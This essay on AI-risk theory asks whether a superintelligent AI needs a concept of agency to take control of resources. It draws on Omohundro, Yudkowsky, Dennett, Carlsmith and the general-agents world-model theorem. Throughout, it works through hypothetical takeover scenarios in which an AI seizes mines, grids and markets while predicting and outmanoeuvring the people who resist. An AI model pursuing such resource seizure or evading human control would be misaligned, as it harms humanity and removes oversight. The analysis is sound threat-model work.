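# Whether a superintelligent AI must be good at identifying agents to take control of resources

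## What the question asks

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical artificial system that far outperforms people at most kinds of task. Writers on AI safety have long worried that such a system, whatever its goal, would take so many resources that little would be left for humanity. People, companies, states and other AIs already hold or seek those resources, and they react to losing them. The question is whether the AI could take control of the resources without being good at recognising these parties as agents, meaning things with aims of their own. It belongs to the theory of AI risk and draws on game theory, the philosophy of mind and some physics.

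Suppose an AI in a data centre on Earth has the goal of controlling as much matter and energy as possible. It first goes after iron and electricity. A mining company owns the ore, a utility sells the electricity, a government licenses both, and a rival firm runs a second AI that is after the same power stations. If the first AI buys up transformers, traders see the shortage coming and bid up the price. If it breaks into the utility's network, the engineers close the hole, and it has to find another way in. Floods and hard rock also get in the AI's way, but they don't adapt to what it does as the traders and engineers do.

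The claim that an AI would seek resources comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless designers explicitly counteract them, so even a harmless-looking goal can lead to harmful behaviour. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists the resources as time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). An AI could turn these into extra hardware, backups and protection, which help with almost any goal.

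In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text, Omohundro says that when others already hold resources, systems will have a motive to take them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, and to gather information by spying and breaking in. Trade and manipulation work only on something that responds to offers and messages. Theft is less clear, because knowing when the guards sleep helps a thief, but a big enough bulldozer can get through the fence without that knowledge. Omohundro adds that most resources are in space, where the AI may meet no owners.

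### Optimisation

Optimisation means steering the future into a small set of outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them. Find the outcome that came about, and work out what share *p* of all outcomes ranks at least as high. (Where outcomes are not equally likely, *p* is the probability of landing at least that high with nobody steering.) The optimisation power, in bits, is

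−log₂ *p*

so each additional bit means hitting a target half the size.

Suppose the AI can reach ten ore deposits and, with nobody steering, a fair coin toss would decide whether the AI or someone else got each one. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Getting all ten deposits is the best of these, so *p* = 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. Getting nine scores about 6.5 bits, because eleven of the 1,024 outcomes are at least that good, and getting eight scores about 4.2. If the deposits were harder to get, so that the AI's chance at each without steering was one in four, getting all ten would score 20 bits. The worse odds might come from a rival company with guards or from shafts that tend to flood, and the score would be the same either way.

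The measure has weaknesses. Yudkowsky expected that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems, and offered it as a standard against which to compare cruder methods. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power*, a later online discussion, said it had little practical use. Commenters under the original post objected that it leaves out how many tries a system took, and that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied to the wealth objection that raw bits in one domain do not amount to intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimisation across domains. The wealth objection matters most here, because an AI that begins with a fortune can collect ten deposits without being clever about anything, including people.

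Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts from physics instead of preferences. On Flint's definition, an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations (its basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still arrives at 1.41421. Another is a crew building a house inside a sealed chamber. If some walls are removed at night, the crew puts them back the next day. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. Neither is a satellite, since it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

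Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the end state is, while Flint looks at how robustly the system reaches it, which is a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom if it is shoved. With a robot whose goal is to get it there, the ball also reaches the bottom if there is a wall across the slope.

Neither definition refers to agents in the world that the system steers. Yudkowsky's recipe needs a preference ordering, and so something that has those preferences, but it places no condition on what the outcomes contain. Under Flint's definition, a guard, a lawsuit and a landslide all count as disturbances. *Order-theoretic optimization*, from Dovetail, a research group that works on such definitions, states explicitly that the system need not even contain a distinct optimiser. Flint's example of such a system is a tree, which grows back from a cut trunk although it has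 no separate part that optimises the rest. Other definitions may replace these two, since no formal definition is generally accepted, as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* acknowledges.

Under either definition, then, an AI could in principle optimise very strongly without knowing about any agents. It is harder to say whether it could do so on Earth, where people such as guards and lawyers choose how to interfere based on what the AI is planning.

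### Entropy

Narrowing the future to a few outcomes sounds like reducing disorder, which the second law of thermodynamics limits. Thermodynamic entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of matter are consistent with what an observer can see. Under the second law, the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. Entropy can fall in one part of the system only if it rises by at least as much elsewhere, as when a refrigerator cools the milk inside it and warms the kitchen.

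Yudkowsky's quantity is also a kind of entropy, but it is relative to a preference ordering, and the second law does not prevent it from falling. Yudkowsky's example is a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch to the good setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. The photon's state does not affect the ordering, so the world now ranks higher even though its total physical entropy has not gone down. This works only if the preferences depend on some variables and not others. A mind that cared equally about the switch and every photon would have nowhere to put the displaced entropy.

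The two notions also differ in the other direction. The universe as a whole drifts towards maximum entropy, which looks like a system heading for a target. Flint denies that this is optimisation, except perhaps in an extremely weak sense, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to a uniform gas, so the target is almost as large as the set of states that lead to it.

Creating local order does require free energy, though, and produces waste heat that has to be released elsewhere. This is one reason an AI with almost any large physical project would value energy.

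### Identifying agents

An agent here means a system whose behaviour aims at outcomes and would change if its actions had different effects. A mining company is an agent because it would dig elsewhere if its current site stopped yielding ore. A ball in a valley is not an agent, because it would roll downhill regardless of what that led to. Researchers have built formal tests for agents based on this idea.

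It is not always clear which systems count as agents. Flint classes a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, yet a tree shaded on one side grows towards the other. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, argues that dealing with the risks of AI agents requires a preliminary account of what an agent is, whether biological, social, abstract or artificial. One account may not fit them all. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* argued that the senses of "agent" in ethics, finance, psychology and other fields do not refer to a single concept. If so, an AI has no single category to learn, and it could be excellent at identifying people but hopeless at identifying companies.

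"Identifying agents" can also cover three different abilities. The least demanding conceptually is predicting systems that happen to be agents. An AI could learn from records that the utility resets its passwords within six hours of a break-in, just as it could learn that a river rises within six hours of rain, with no notion that anyone is behind the passwords. Yudkowsky allowed for an extreme version of this, in which a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance (the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires) because it could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine.

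*Possible principles of superagency*, an essay on what more-than-human agency might look like, similarly describes a superagent that treats people and institutions like any other system with inputs and outputs. But that superagent still considers the consequences of seeming rude. It is hard to see how it could do so in a new situation without some idea of what other people think.

Identifying agents, in the strict sense, means distinguishing them from non-agents, such as telling a utility company's security team from a river. An AI can do this well and still be bad at predicting what agents will do. For example, it might work out that somebody is directing lorries around its checkpoints but have no idea which road they will take tomorrow.

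Another ability is inferring goals and beliefs. For example, an AI might infer that the lorries belong to a rival firm, that the firm wants the copper, and that its managers believe nobody watches the northern road. The AI can draw such inferences without doing any sorting if someone has told it where the agent is, just as a chess program doesn't have to discover that it has an opponent.

In Yudkowsky's account, an observer who is unsure whether an optimiser is present needs separate evidence to establish that there is one, to work out what it wants, and to estimate how powerful it is. The hypothesis is useful only if it then predicts the remaining observations well enough to make up for the evidence already used. For example, anyone who sees thirty coin tosses land in a random-looking string could say that a mind wanted exactly that string, but the claim is useless because stating what the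 mind wanted takes as many words as listing the tosses.

### Three meanings of "must"

An argument that settles one version of "must" can leave the others untouched. The claim that a superintelligent AI must be good at identifying agents could mean any of these:

1. Identifying agents is logically necessary. No possible AI could take control of resources without it.
2. It is necessary in practice. An AI that starts on Earth, among people who can resist it and perhaps switch it off, would lose without it.
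3. A superintelligent AI is likely to acquire the ability, whether or not it needs it.

A single coherent scenario in which an AI takes control of resources without identifying agents is enough to refute the logical claim. Such scenarios are easy to construct; for example, an AI alone on a lifeless planet could take the whole planet. The practical claim is about odds, which depend on facts that a hypothetical scenario can't establish: how strong the AI is at the start, how much computation it can use, and how quickly people notice. Whether an AI is likely to become good at identifying agents depends mostly on how it learns. One that learned from human writing would have encountered many people and their schemes before it ever competed with anyone for resources. The claim about acquisition could therefore be true even if the practical claim were false.

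If "superintelligent" means better than people at everything, the answer is trivially yes, but that doesn't show whether an AI needs to be good at identifying agents to take control of resources. The more interesting reading allows for an AI that is superhuman at engineering and poor at dealing with people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to have an uneven profile like this, with superhuman capacities in some domains, subhuman performance in others, and surprising errors even where it is strong. Being "good at" identifying agents is also a matter of degree. An AI that notices governments but overlooks teenage hackers can identify agents to some extent, so the practical question is how much of the ability is enough.

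Whether the AI is itself an agent is a separate dispute. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argued that the danger lies in strong optimisation and treated agency mainly as a way to put that power into effect. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the two are not independent on any reasonable definition, and that a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac answered that coming up with good next actions is still different from being the agent that carries them out. Neither position settles whether the system can identify *other* agents. For example, a program that flags which social media accounts have people behind them can tell agents from non-agents without pursuing any goal, while a robot with the goal of moving a vase across a room may not distinguish its owner's legs from furniture.

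### Why the answer matters

Experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI. More than 100 of them contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report found that some experts consider such a loss implausible and others think it sufficiently likely. They may disagree partly because they differ on how easy a takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic analyses of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many paths. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated.

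The assumption could fail if an AI needed to identify agents in order to take control of resources. An AI that was excellent at engineering but poor at understanding people would then have fewer ways to take control, and its first attempts might fail publicly while there was still time to respond. If taking control doesn't require this skill, an AI's poor understanding of people is no reason to lower a forecast of its success.

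The answer also matters to designers of safer systems. One commenter on *Decomposing Agency* thought it would be useful to construct agents with only as much agency as a task requires. That concerns the AI's own agency, but designers could also try to limit its knowledge of other agents, by building a system that is good at engineering but has little grasp of what an agent is. This restriction would hold back a dangerous system only if the practical claim is true, and only as long as the system did not learn the concept by itself.

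## The case that a capable AI would need a concept of agency

An AI that is after copper and electricity on Earth has to get past traders, engineers and governments. The argument that it would need a concept of agency, meaning a reusable internal representation that applies to agents in general, has four premises:

1. Most resources on Earth have owners or guardians that respond to attempts to take them.
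2. How they respond depends on what they want and what they know.
3. The cheapest predictor of their behaviour that stays accurate in new circumstances represents those wants and beliefs.
4. An optimiser with limited computation will use that predictor.

If all four are true, an AI competing for resources on Earth will represent the wants and beliefs of whoever is in its way. It will also need to tell which things have wants and beliefs, so that it doesn't waste effort looking for them in things like rivers. The argument doesn't cover an AI that has no rivals or has unlimited computation, so at most it supports the practical claim and makes it more likely that a capable AI would learn to identify agents.

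### Owners that respond

The premise about owners is largely true of the things an AI would want first. Somebody owns almost every working copper mine, power station and data centre, and would notice losing it. Nobody lives on the deep seabed or uses most of the sunlight that falls on the open ocean, but the AI would need machines to collect these resources, and people own the factories that make the machines. The premise gets weaker once the AI has its own factories, and it may fail altogether in space, where Omohundro says most resources are. Owners also have to respond in time to make a difference, and a government that needs three weeks to agree on a response can't stop a plan that takes three days.

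*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the role of wants and knowledge with a restaurant window sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign works better in New York than in Tokyo because New Yorkers are more likely to come away believing that lunch is free. An observer can predict the size of the crowd better from what passers-by take the sign to mean than from its colour or typeface. Similarly, a notice about a gas leak will empty a substation if the staff believe it, but a guard who knows that the gas was cut off last year will stay.

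Some responses don't depend on anyone's beliefs at the time. A circuit breaker trips at a fixed current, and a bank's software freezes an account when transfers pass a set limit. Large organisations also follow written procedures, so an AI that has read the manual can often predict what they will do without considering what anyone wants. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) called this way of predicting the "design stance". It assumes that a thing will behave as it was designed to, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for.

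The design stance predicts an organisation's behaviour only in situations that its design covers. A utility's manual may cover one stolen password but not an AI that has stolen all of them. In that case, the utility's response depends on what its managers fear and what they think is going on. An attempt to take control of a large share of the world's resources would put many organisations in situations that their manuals don't cover, so the premise about wants and knowledge is probably true in the cases that matter most.

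### Martians who know only physics

Predicting behaviour from wants and beliefs is called the intentional stance, and Dennett described it as a procedure. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer then works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, starting from basics such as survival, food and comfort. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. False beliefs need a special explanation. For example, a guard may wrongly think a lorry is empty because a colleague he trusts told him so.

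The intentional stance rarely lets an observer predict one exact action. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and the stance narrows the options to those. It also works to some degree on things that few people would call agents. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and used this idea to protect a water pump. An AI could therefore use the stance without distinguishing agents from anything else. To identify agents, it would have to notice where the stance improves its predictions. Dennett points out that one could describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could predict that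 without it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians of vastly superior intelligence who could predict people from physics alone. They would see Wall Street as clouds of subatomic particles rather than brokers and bids, yet could still work out the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* reconstructs the difficulty, Dennett had ruled out the lectern as a believer by counting something as a believer only if the intentional stance is required to predict it well. Since the Martians don't require the stance to predict anybody, people would count as believers for one another but not for the Martians, and whether anyone has beliefs would depend on the observer.

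Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this miss a real pattern, even if all their predictions come true.

He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They listen as Mrs Gardner answers a call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a great many interactions, including the braking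 that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling made none of these calculations.

Dennett himself pointed out a flaw in the story. The Martian makes a bet with the Earthling, and so already treats one human being as something with beliefs and a wish to win. He concluded that Martians might fail to recognise people as agents but could not lack the concept of an agent, because anything that observes, theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance towards itself. In a footnote he considered invulnerable beings that do none of these things, and said he could not see why anyone would call them intelligent.

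This reply supports the argument about resources less than it seems to. Martians who can calculate the effect of every option on every particle could take the assets traded on the New York Stock Exchange without noticing that it has brokers. They would miss a real pattern, but that would not hinder them. The point about self-understanding also doesn't show that an AI would apply the concept of agency to others. An AI could represent itself as an agent with plans and still treat humanity as a natural process like the weather. And an AI that took over the power grid without theorising about itself would be just as much of a problem even if philosophers declined to call it intelligent.

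### What it costs to predict from physics

The Martians can do this because their computing power is unlimited. An AI's is limited, and Dennett's *Real Patterns* gives a way to measure the difference this makes. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. Dennett printed a frame of 900 dots, in rows of ten black dots followed by ten white ones, with some errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, but giving the rule and then the exceptions takes far fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions.

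He then turned to the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, governed by one law. At each tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. In principle, someone could build a working computer out of moving groups of cells and have it play chess. An observer who applies the law cell by cell can predict the next chess move perfectly, but has to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ cell updates. An observer who realises that the pattern is playing chess can look for White's best move instead. That prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or a stray group of cells may wreck the computer.

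Dennett thought the saving in computation was just as large in the ordinary world. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when somebody throws a brick at them, but tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve will always be intractable. *True Believers* had answered Nozick by claiming that the patterns the Martians miss are real. The computation they save makes them useful too, especially to a planner, which has to predict what would follow from each of its options. If an AI is choosing among a thousand ways of telling a broker to sell, the physical method needs a thousand separate calculations. An AI that sees that all thousand amount to the same order needs only one. Missing that pattern would therefore greatly increase the AI's computation, although it made no difference to the Martians.

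*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay its author calls highly speculative, claims that modelling human society from its particles without approximations would take a computer larger than Earth. The AI would first have to measure the positions of all the particles. The intentional stance also requires less measurement, since Mrs Gardner's half of one telephone call was enough to make the prediction.

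This rules out predicting people from particles, but an AI might still use a level of description between particles and beliefs, such as brain activity, statistics about crowds, or a long record of what happened on similar occasions. Consulting a record takes little computation, but records are less useful in new circumstances. Suppose an engineer has one of five possible aims and may or may not know each of ten facts, such as that a password has leaked. That makes 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 combinations. An AI that records what engineers do in each combination needs 5,120 entries and has no basis for predicting what they will do in a combination it has never met. An AI that represents the aims and facts separately needs fifteen items and a general rule for finding actions that further an aim. Applying the rule takes computation, because the AI has to solve the engineer's problem itself, but the rule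 also works for combinations that nobody has seen.

It is harder to show that, of all such descriptions, wants and beliefs take the least computation to use. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find something so much better that people would give up talk of beliefs. Dennett accepted that a more valuable general system of description was possible, but doubted it because a more detailed system would predict more of the exceptions but take more computation to use. Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much computation is available. A superintelligent AI might find it worthwhile to use a description too unwieldy for any human, and its predictor would then serve the same purpose as the intentional stance without containing anything a person would recognise as a belief.

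The trade-off can also favor less detail. Dennett borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area with ants in it. An AI strong enough to deal with people in bulk may need no more detail about them than the anteater needs about ants. The intentional stance is hard to apply to a rival AI, because the stance starts from a list of likely desires and nobody has such a list for a machine whose goals may be very odd.

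That leaves the premise that an optimiser with limited computation will use the cheap predictor. Some evidence in its favour comes from people, whose learning of internal models, according to *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, can be understood as the extraction of patterns of this kind from what they sense. But limited computation doesn't produce a concept of agency by itself. A spider has very little computation and catches flies with, presumably, no idea of what a fly wants. The AI has to have enough capacity to run such a model, too little to do without one, and a way of learning that finds it. (One that learned from human writing would meet the concept ready-made.)

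Even then, the AI might not represent the concept explicitly. Dennett argued that a mind need not explicitly represent sensible rules of thought, just as a bird's wing does not explicitly represent the principles of aerodynamics. An AI with thousands of well-adjusted habits could handle people very well without any single representation that applies to agents in general.

### Predicting who will win

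The best support for the premise about which predictor needs the least computation comes from cases where nobody can foresee the individual actions. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger in an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving him to the airport. The passenger can't predict any individual turn, but he can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. To do this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads, but he doesn't need to know where in the city they started.

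In the chess version, a weak player tries to guess the next move of either Garry Kasparov or an ordinary grandmaster. He can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is more skilled affects only his prediction of who will win.

The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write a story about someone much more intelligent than himself. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they knew it would try to win.

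The entry then adds a second player, RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If the observer has no idea what Deep Blue will play and gives each of twenty legal moves 5%, RandomBlue is equally likely to make any of them. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

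An unlikely move also means something different from each player. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so when it plays one that looked unlikely, the observer should suspect that the move is better than he realised and that the game is going worse for him than he thought. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one at random, and he should expect to win sooner. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but he also believes that Deep Blue has a goal and chooses its moves well enough to reach it.

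An observer with unlimited computation could predict the result of Deep Blue's game without attributing a goal to it, by working out every line of play that follows from its program. As with the Martians, an observer needs the goal because its computation is limited. A superintelligent AI would often be better at predicting people than they are at predicting each other, but with a rival AI of similar ability it would still be like the passenger in the car, who can predict the destination but not each turn. The driver doesn't have to be unusually intelligent for this to happen, so the AI would also be in that position with a mining company that knew the local roads and officials if the AI didn't.

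One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is almost impossible to calculate, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody credits gravity with intelligence. Another replied that the probabilities at each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball ends up, which isn't true of Kasparov's moves. A third compared the driver to a thermostat. The temperature of a room is predictable even though the times at which the heating comes on are not, and he saw nothing mysterious in this because that is what control systems do. This is a fair objection to calling the prediction mysterious, but the prediction still uses the temperature somebody set on the thermostat, which plays the part of a goal.

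Ratings are a more serious alternative to a concept of agency. We can use a table of past results to predict that Kasparov will beat a grandmaster without knowing what either of them wants. This works only while the game stays the same. In the variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all his pieces. Someone who has learned only that Kasparov's games tend to end with the opponent's king trapped will expect that to happen again. If they also knew that he plays to win, they would expect him to give pieces away.

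The effect disappears in simple, closed domains. Arbital notes that if the best play is already known, no opponent can surprise anyone with better play. Two adults playing noughts and crosses are an example. An AI so far ahead of people that it could see every reply open to them wouldn't need to work out which one they wanted. It could prepare for the reply that was worst for it, as minimax play does.

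### Strategic awareness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith included a related condition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might disempower humanity. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and have strategic awareness. He called a system strategically aware if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

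Suppose an AI considers seizing the control room of a regional power grid. If it models only the machinery, it will predict that it will then have the electricity, and it will misjudge what the control room is worth because it has left out how people would respond. An AI with a model accurate enough to count as strategically aware would also predict that engineers will start switching stations by hand, that the government will send soldiers, and that other grid operators will cut their connections.

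Strategic awareness therefore requires the AI to predict how people respond, at least where their responses affect who keeps power. The condition doesn't specify how the AI makes the prediction. Nozick's Martians would meet it, since they know precisely what would follow from a seizure of the grid. Getting from strategic awareness to a concept of agency requires the further, uncertain claim that the most efficient way to predict people uses that concept. Carlsmith was also describing systems that might seek power because they understand what it is good for. An AI that gathered resources by habit could accumulate many of them without strategic awareness.

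### General agents contain world models

Carlsmith's condition assumes that the AI has a model of the world. AI researchers have long asked whether flexible, goal-directed behaviour needs a predictive model of the environment, or whether an agent can learn good responses directly. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and co-authors try to prove that an agent must have learned such a model if it can reach a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, whether or not anyone built one in.

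The theorem assumes a fully observed Markov process, which means that the agent sees the environment's complete state and that the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a later extension, adds in its summary of the original framework that the environment is finite and "communicating", so the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and a situation and returns an action. It need not be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far its chance of success can fall short of the best possible for each goal in a large set.

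The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that a command opens a certain valve with a probability of 0.3, but the investigators don't know this. They give the agent the goal of correctly betting whether the valve will open more than 20 times in 100 tries. Before sending the command 100 times, the agent must switch on a red lamp to bet that it will, or a green lamp to bet that it won't. A competent agent chooses red, because it can't change how likely the valve is to open and can only do well by betting on the likelier outcome. The investigators then raise the threshold to 21, 22 and so on. The agent changes to green at about 30, so they estimate the probability as 30 out of 100. They repeat this for every state, action and result to obtain a model of the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

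An imperfect agent may change lamps at slightly the wrong number, but only where the two bets are nearly equally good, because elsewhere a wrong bet would break the regret bound. The two bets are nearly equal only within some fraction of a standard deviation of the average. For *n* commands and a probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of openings is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or about 4.6 in this example. Dividing by *n* to turn a number of openings into a probability gives an error proportional to

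√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The error therefore shrinks as 1/√*n*, so using goals with four times as many steps halves it. An agent that can manage only short goals reveals much less about its environment. The 2026 extension relaxes the requirement that the agent see everything, and shows that agents less general than the original theorem assumed still contain enough information to build a model of their environment.

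If the environment includes engineers and guards, the theorem covers them too. An AI that reliably reaches many different goals in a world with people in it must contain accurate information about what people do. This is good support for the claim that a capable AI would predict agents, but some of the theorem's assumptions fit a struggle over resources badly. It assumes a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other, but an AI that people have permanently switched off cannot return to an earlier state. It also assumes that the AI observes the full state, which is even less realistic. An engineer's next action depends on what she knows, so the state must include her knowledge for the process to be Markov, and the AI can then observe that knowledge directly. The extension to partial observability is closer to the real situation, where the AI would have to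 infer what she knows from what she does.

The theorem leaves open whether the AI represents people *as agents*. The model the investigators extract is a list of probabilities, in which the utility's password resets and the river's rise after rain would be the same kind of entry, with nothing to distinguish the engineers from the river. The extraction also shows only that the AI's behaviour contains this information. A concept of agency is something the AI uses to predict or influence others, and investigators can recover information from habits that the AI never uses as a model.

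A world model can also be accurate about some things and poor on others. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use the term for many things, from learned simulators to models that generate video, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The theorem guarantees accuracy only across the goals at which the agent is competent. An AI that is superhuman at metallurgy but bad at dealing with people could have an excellent model of furnaces and a poor model of the people who run them.

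*General agents contain world models* also compares its result with two related problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, while inverse planning derives a goal from a world model and behaviour. The theorem derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. To work out what the engineers want, the AI would have to do inverse planning, which requires a world model and a record of what they have done. According to the theorem, a general agent already has a world model, and it can collect the record by watching the engineers. It would still have to identify them as things whose behaviour might have a goal.

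Suppose two AIs have each spent a year in the same town and can predict every resident equally well. One has learned a separate set of habits for each resident. The other has learned what people in general tend to want and how they come to know things, then added details for each resident. The theorem applies to both. When a stranger arrives and starts asking about the power station, the second AI already has some idea of what the stranger might want, while the first has to start from nothing.

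## The case that it could succeed without one

An AI that has learned each resident's habits separately can predict little about a stranger who comes to town, but it may never need to deal with strangers individually. A power company can predict fairly well how much electricity a town will use tomorrow morning without knowing who will put the kettle on at seven. Nozick's Martians could do without the concept of an agent because they had unlimited computation, but an AI with ordinary limits might manage without it in other ways.

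### Forecasting crowds

Traffic engineers forecast the morning rush from earlier counts, and utilities forecast demand from the hour and the temperature, without needing to know where anyone is going or what they want.

The method works surprisingly well even in finance, where people's aims might seem to matter most. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, modelled a stock exchange on which everyone trades at random. Impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best price available. Patient traders leave an order with a price limit, which waits in a queue until somebody accepts it or the trader withdraws it. None of them has an aim, or even an opinion about whether the price is too high. The model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which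 anyone offers to buy:

spread = (*μ*/*α*) × *f*(*ε*), where *ε* = *σδ*/*μ* and *f*(*ε*) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86 *ε*^(3/4)

Here *μ* is the number of shares per minute that impatient traders buy or sell, *α* is the rate at which patient orders arrive at each price, *δ* is the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders, and *σ* is the size of an order. Suppose impatient traders trade 100 shares a minute in orders of 100, and patient traders offer 500 new shares a minute for every 1% of price. If traders cancel a tenth of the waiting orders each minute, *ε* is 0.1, *f* is about 0.61, and the spread is about 0.12%, or 12p on a £100 share. Doubling the rate of patient orders halves the spread.

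Farmer and his co-authors derived their predictions before they looked at any data, then tested them on roughly six million orders and cancellations for eleven London Stock Exchange stocks over 21 months. The model explained 96% of the variance across stocks in the bid-ask spread and 76% of the variance in how fast prices wandered. Their only free choice was the range of prices within which they counted orders.

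This kind of prediction is less useful than it sounds. Farmer and colleagues compared their formula to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature at one moment but doesn't forecast any of them. They measured the order rates over the same months as the spreads. They also accepted that intelligent traders are essential for explaining the level of prices, which would matter far more than the spread to an AI that wanted to buy up a mining company. A later paper, *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007), adds that the model captures how the spread varies with the flow of orders but gets the absolute size of the effects wrong.

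Random traders do so well partly because rules and budgets limit what anyone can do, regardless of what they want. Farmer and his co-authors cite economist Gary Becker's result that a limited budget is enough to make demand fall when the price rises. If a shopper with £12 buys a random number of loaves, from none to as many as she can afford, she buys six on average at £1 a loaf and three at £2. An AI could predict the drop without knowing whether she likes bread. Similarly, a repair crew that needs two days to reach a substation won't be there tomorrow, whatever its orders are.

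Limits of this kind hold even when people change their minds, but most statistical regularities don't. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this point about governments. Economists fitted equations to past data and used them to work out what a new tax or a higher rate of inflation would do. In general form, such a model is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *e*ₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *e* is a random shock and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from the past. To judge a new policy, economists changed *x* and left *θ* alone. Lucas objected that *θ* summarises how people make decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes *θ* as well.

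One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Let *q* be the probability that a government with no credit brings one in next year, and *p* the probability that a government with a credit keeps it. In Lucas's model, the extra machinery that firms want when the credit starts is proportional to

1 + *r* + (*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*)

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *d* is the share of a machine's value that wears out each year. Lucas used 0.14 and 0.15. If firms expect credits to be very rare but permanent, *q* is near 0, *p* is near 1, and the expression comes to 0.29. If they expect credits to be frequent but always brief, it comes to 1.99, about seven times as much, because firms hurry to buy while the credit lasts. A credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one has about four and a half times the effect of a permanent one. Lucas pointed out that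 these ratios depend on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year. But the machines and the credit are the same in every case, and the only difference is what the firms believe.

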